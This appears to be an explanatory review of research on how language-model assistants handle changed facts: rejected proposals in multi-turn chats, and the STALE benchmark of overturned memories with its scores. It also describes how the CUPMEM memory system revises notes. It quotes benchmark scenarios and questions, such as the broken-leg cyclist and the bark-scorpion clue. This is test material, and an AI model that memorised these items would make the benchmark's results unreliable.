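| In pieces, with two questions that change nothing | 51.0 |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9 |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4 |

Models did worst when the user proposed a change and then dropped it, although this left the task as it was. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then said this revision didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another problem, keeping an old figure after the user had accepted a new one.

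Across ten models, about 60 percent of the errors after a rejected proposal contained the rejected content. Of the errors after an accepted proposal, 31 percent contained the content that the proposal had replaced. The user said plainly which figure to use, so vague instructions can't explain these errors.

Even so, a rejected proposal lowered the models' accuracy by only 8.1 points, compared with 36.3 points for splitting the request. It still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in a single message, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in keeping a rejected idea out of the answer, regardless of the number of turns. Longer exchanges do make this harder. In four models that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, four successive rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for the same number of messages containing only questions.

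The 36.3-point loss is harder to interpret. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 percent when the request came in pieces, though they ranged from a mid-sized open-weight model to Claude Sonnet 5. Such similar scores from different models suggest that something in the conversations or the scoring limited them all. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98 to 95. Some late-2026 models have therefore almost overcome the problem for code, but the overall average is still similar to the one from 2025.

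Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. If an early guess lowers the score, erasing it should help. Splitting the request had lowered five models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B), or 0.186 on average. Erasing the replies raised the average score by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, only about a seventh of the loss.

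That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Erasing the replies raised scores by 0.223 for calling software functions but lowered them by 0.133 for writing code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On tasks with right and wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the request had clearly hurt. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these successes were due to luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the models' answers varied somewhat even with identical settings. A smaller comparison with Qwen3-14B accounted for this by also rerunning the conversations unedited. In that comparison, replacing a single reply raised the score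 by an average of 0.085.

Some early guesses therefore do harm, but they account for only part of the loss, which is a problem for both explanations. Chen and colleagues' results support Laban and colleagues on one point, because models mishandle changes that the user has explicitly settled. Nobody has yet shown how much of the original 39 percent loss would remain if users objected to wrong guesses. In the meantime, an assistant can label its guesses, as in "Three hours, assuming none of them melt," so that users can object more easily.

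### News that overturns an old memory

A user tells an assistant that they bike to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later the user writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday," and asks how to recover. Shortly afterward, the user asks for help planning the week's commute. The assistant could assume, by a persistence default, that the user still cycles to work. The broken leg defeats that assumption until it heals, even though the message about the injury never mentioned cycling.

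In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants notice such changes. Each of their 400 scenarios is a history of fifty chats totaling about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One chat contains the old fact, a later one contains the news that overturns it, and the rest are about other things.

Half of the scenarios contain what Chao and colleagues call a co-referential conflict, in which both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland, without saying anything about leaving Seattle. The other half, including the cyclist scenario, contain what they call a propagated conflict, in which news about one thing affects another and the assistant has to infer the connection.

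They ask about each scenario in three ways, making 1,200 questions in all. For the cyclist, the questions could be:

| Way of asking | Question | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognizes that this has probably changed |
| False premise | Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? | Challenges the assumption or mentions the injury |
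| Practical | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

The models answered each question separately, so a direct question about the injury couldn't affect the answer to a practical one. The next table shows the percentage of good answers. The last two columns show LightMem, an existing memory system, and CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues developed. Both are built on GPT-4o-mini.

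| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact: direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same fact: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same fact: practical | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Linked facts: direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
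| Linked facts: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Linked facts: practical | 55.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested, scoring 55.2 percent overall. When two statements concerned the same fact, it nearly always recognized the change when asked directly, but it challenged a false premise in a question only 30 percent of the time. Between the same two kinds of question, Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 76 to 4 percent. These models had the information and could interpret it, but they answered according to the question's wording instead. Almost every model did worse when the statements concerned linked facts than when they concerned the same fact.

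The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so the scores describe models available at that time. The scores also depend on what counts as going along with a false premise. A model that writes a bike maintenance plan for a user with a broken leg, without mentioning the leg, has still done something useful, because the bike needs maintenance anyway. The omission matters more in another of Chao and colleagues' examples, where a user with a leg in a cast asks for a new cycling route to work for the next day, but the scoring treats both omissions alike.

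### When is a clue strong enough?

In Chao and colleagues' main example of linked facts, a user has become used to the pace of life in Portland. The user later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the relentless dry heat for driving it indoors. Bark scorpions live in deserts, so the assistant should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland.

But the user might be on vacation, working away for a month or staying with relatives. The scorpion is good evidence of where the user is, but weaker evidence of where they live. Suppose the assistant was 95 percent sure that the user still lived in Portland, which is odds of 19 to 1. If people who have moved away are ten times as likely to tell this story as people who still live there, the odds fall to 19 to 10, or 66 percent. If they are a hundred times as likely, the odds fall to 19 to 100, or 16 percent. The assistant can't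 tell from the conversation which figure is closer, so it should stop assuming the user lives in Portland and ask.

The scoring allows for such doubt on the direct question, which a model passes if it recognizes that the old fact *may* no longer be true. To pass the practical question, the model has to give advice that fits the new situation, and the grader rejects answers that are too vague. Asking "Are you still in Portland?" would be a sensible response to the scorpion but could easily fail.

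A language model wrote the scenarios. For linked facts, it was told to act as a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues in casual dialogue, which helps explain the scorpion scenario. At least one researcher then reviewed each scenario and rejected any where the news was too weak to overturn the old fact or where the two were only loosely connected. The scorpion scenario shows how much that judgment can vary. The broken-leg scenario is a much better item because a broken leg would stop most people from cycling to work.

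Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240. When they disagreed, the model was usually too strict, and it rejected about one in six of the practical answers that the human graders accepted. The human graders applied the same scoring rules to the same scenarios, so their agreement with the model shows that the grading was consistent but doesn't show that every clue proves what its author intended.

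The timing of a question also matters, because an injured leg heals. Chao and colleagues had a model estimate the latest date on which the news would still affect the answer, and they adjusted the question's date when necessary. This gave the injury a lifetime, much as McDermott gave lifetimes to facts about cats and boulders. Each scenario contains only one change, so STALE doesn't test whether an assistant would suggest cycling again once the cast was off.

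### Why a search brings back the old memory

Reading 150,000 tokens before every answer is slow and expensive, so many assistants store short notes about the user and search them when a question arrives. The search typically converts the question and each note into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieves the notes closest to the question. A request for a cycling route is close to a note about cycling to work but much further from a note about a basketball injury, even if the injury note is newer and matters more.

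On questions with a false premise, LightMem's search ranked the old fact first 84.5 percent of the time and the new one first 7.5 percent of the time. The new fact was among the twenty retrieved notes in 77.5 percent of cases, but the model still failed 99 percent of those. In one example, a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin seemed to want resources in Seattle. The search ranked the old note first and the best note about Austin tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. When asked directly, the same system had answered that the user now lived in Austin.

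Practical requests mention neither the old fact nor the new one, and the search ranked the old note first only 25.5 percent of the time. But even when the search found the new fact, the model failed 78.6 percent of the time, so better ranking alone wouldn't solve the problem. The notes contradict each other and nothing marks one as out of date, so the model has to resolve the conflict again for every question.

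LightMem could have prevented this when it stored the new fact. It retrieved the three most closely related notes, which included the old fact 60.5 percent of the time, but it flagged only 3.3 percent of those old notes as needing an update.

Revision is much easier when new information directly replaces an old fact. *TEPA* (2026) describes a memory system that withdraws outdated notes. It reports 89 percent correct answers on a test of such updates, compared with 63 percent without withdrawal. Simply overwriting the previous value with the latest one also scored 89 percent. Overwriting doesn't work in the cyclist example, because "has a broken leg" and "cycles to work" aren't two values of the same thing.

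### Revising memories as they arrive

CUPMEM does the work when the news comes in. It files each note under one of ten areas of the user's life, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport. When the cyclist reports the injury, the system proceeds in five steps:

1. It extracts the new fact, a broken leg, and files it under health and mobility.
2. It compares the new fact with existing notes on the same matter and adds, refines or replaces as needed.
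3. It considers which other areas the injury could affect, such as transport, and finds the note about cycling to work.
4. A language model decides whether that note still holds, is out of date, needs replacing, or leaves the current situation unknown.
5. When the user later asks about commuting, the system checks what the question assumes and answers only from notes that still hold.

In AGM terms, replacing a note is revision, while marking the situation as unknown is closer to contraction. Marking it as unknown works well in the scorpion example, since the assistant can stop relying on Portland without naming another city. It also works for the cyclist, who hasn't said how else they will get to work. CUPMEM archives outdated notes instead of deleting them, much as Doyle's program kept statements it had retracted. A message that the leg had healed could therefore, in principle, lead the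 system to restore its note of the old habit.

Each note also keeps its supporting evidence, which matters for later corrections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, describes an experiment by Kwon in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source. The error then became impossible to correct, and the assistant did worse than one with no memory at all. When the source was saved first, the problem went away. Ana's assistant would have the same problem if it had saved "the 2:05 arrives on time" without noting that this came from last winter's timetable.

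CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2. Most of its advantage over Gemini comes from challenging false premises, which it did in 78 percent of scenarios about the same fact and 75 percent of those about linked facts. On practical requests, such as planning a commute, it scored only 32 and 43 percent, compared with 71 and 55 for Gemini, which had no special memory. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model.

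The extra decisions are also expensive. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, although another memory system, A-Mem, cost $0.38 and scored only 5.1 percent. CUPMEM depends on a fixed list of areas, so it may miss changes outside it. Chao and colleagues drew up the list without using STALE's scenarios, but they designed the system to fix failures they had seen on that test, so its score there may overstate how well it works.

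The old fact is out of date in every STALE scenario, so an assistant that responded to every old memory with "that may have changed" would do very well on direct questions and false premises. Park and colleagues made the same criticism of two earlier tests. The cyclist's broken leg changes how the user gets to work but not where the office is or when work starts, and an assistant should still remember those facts. *TRACE* (2026) therefore combines STALE's 200 scenarios about linked facts with other tests in which the old information is still useful.
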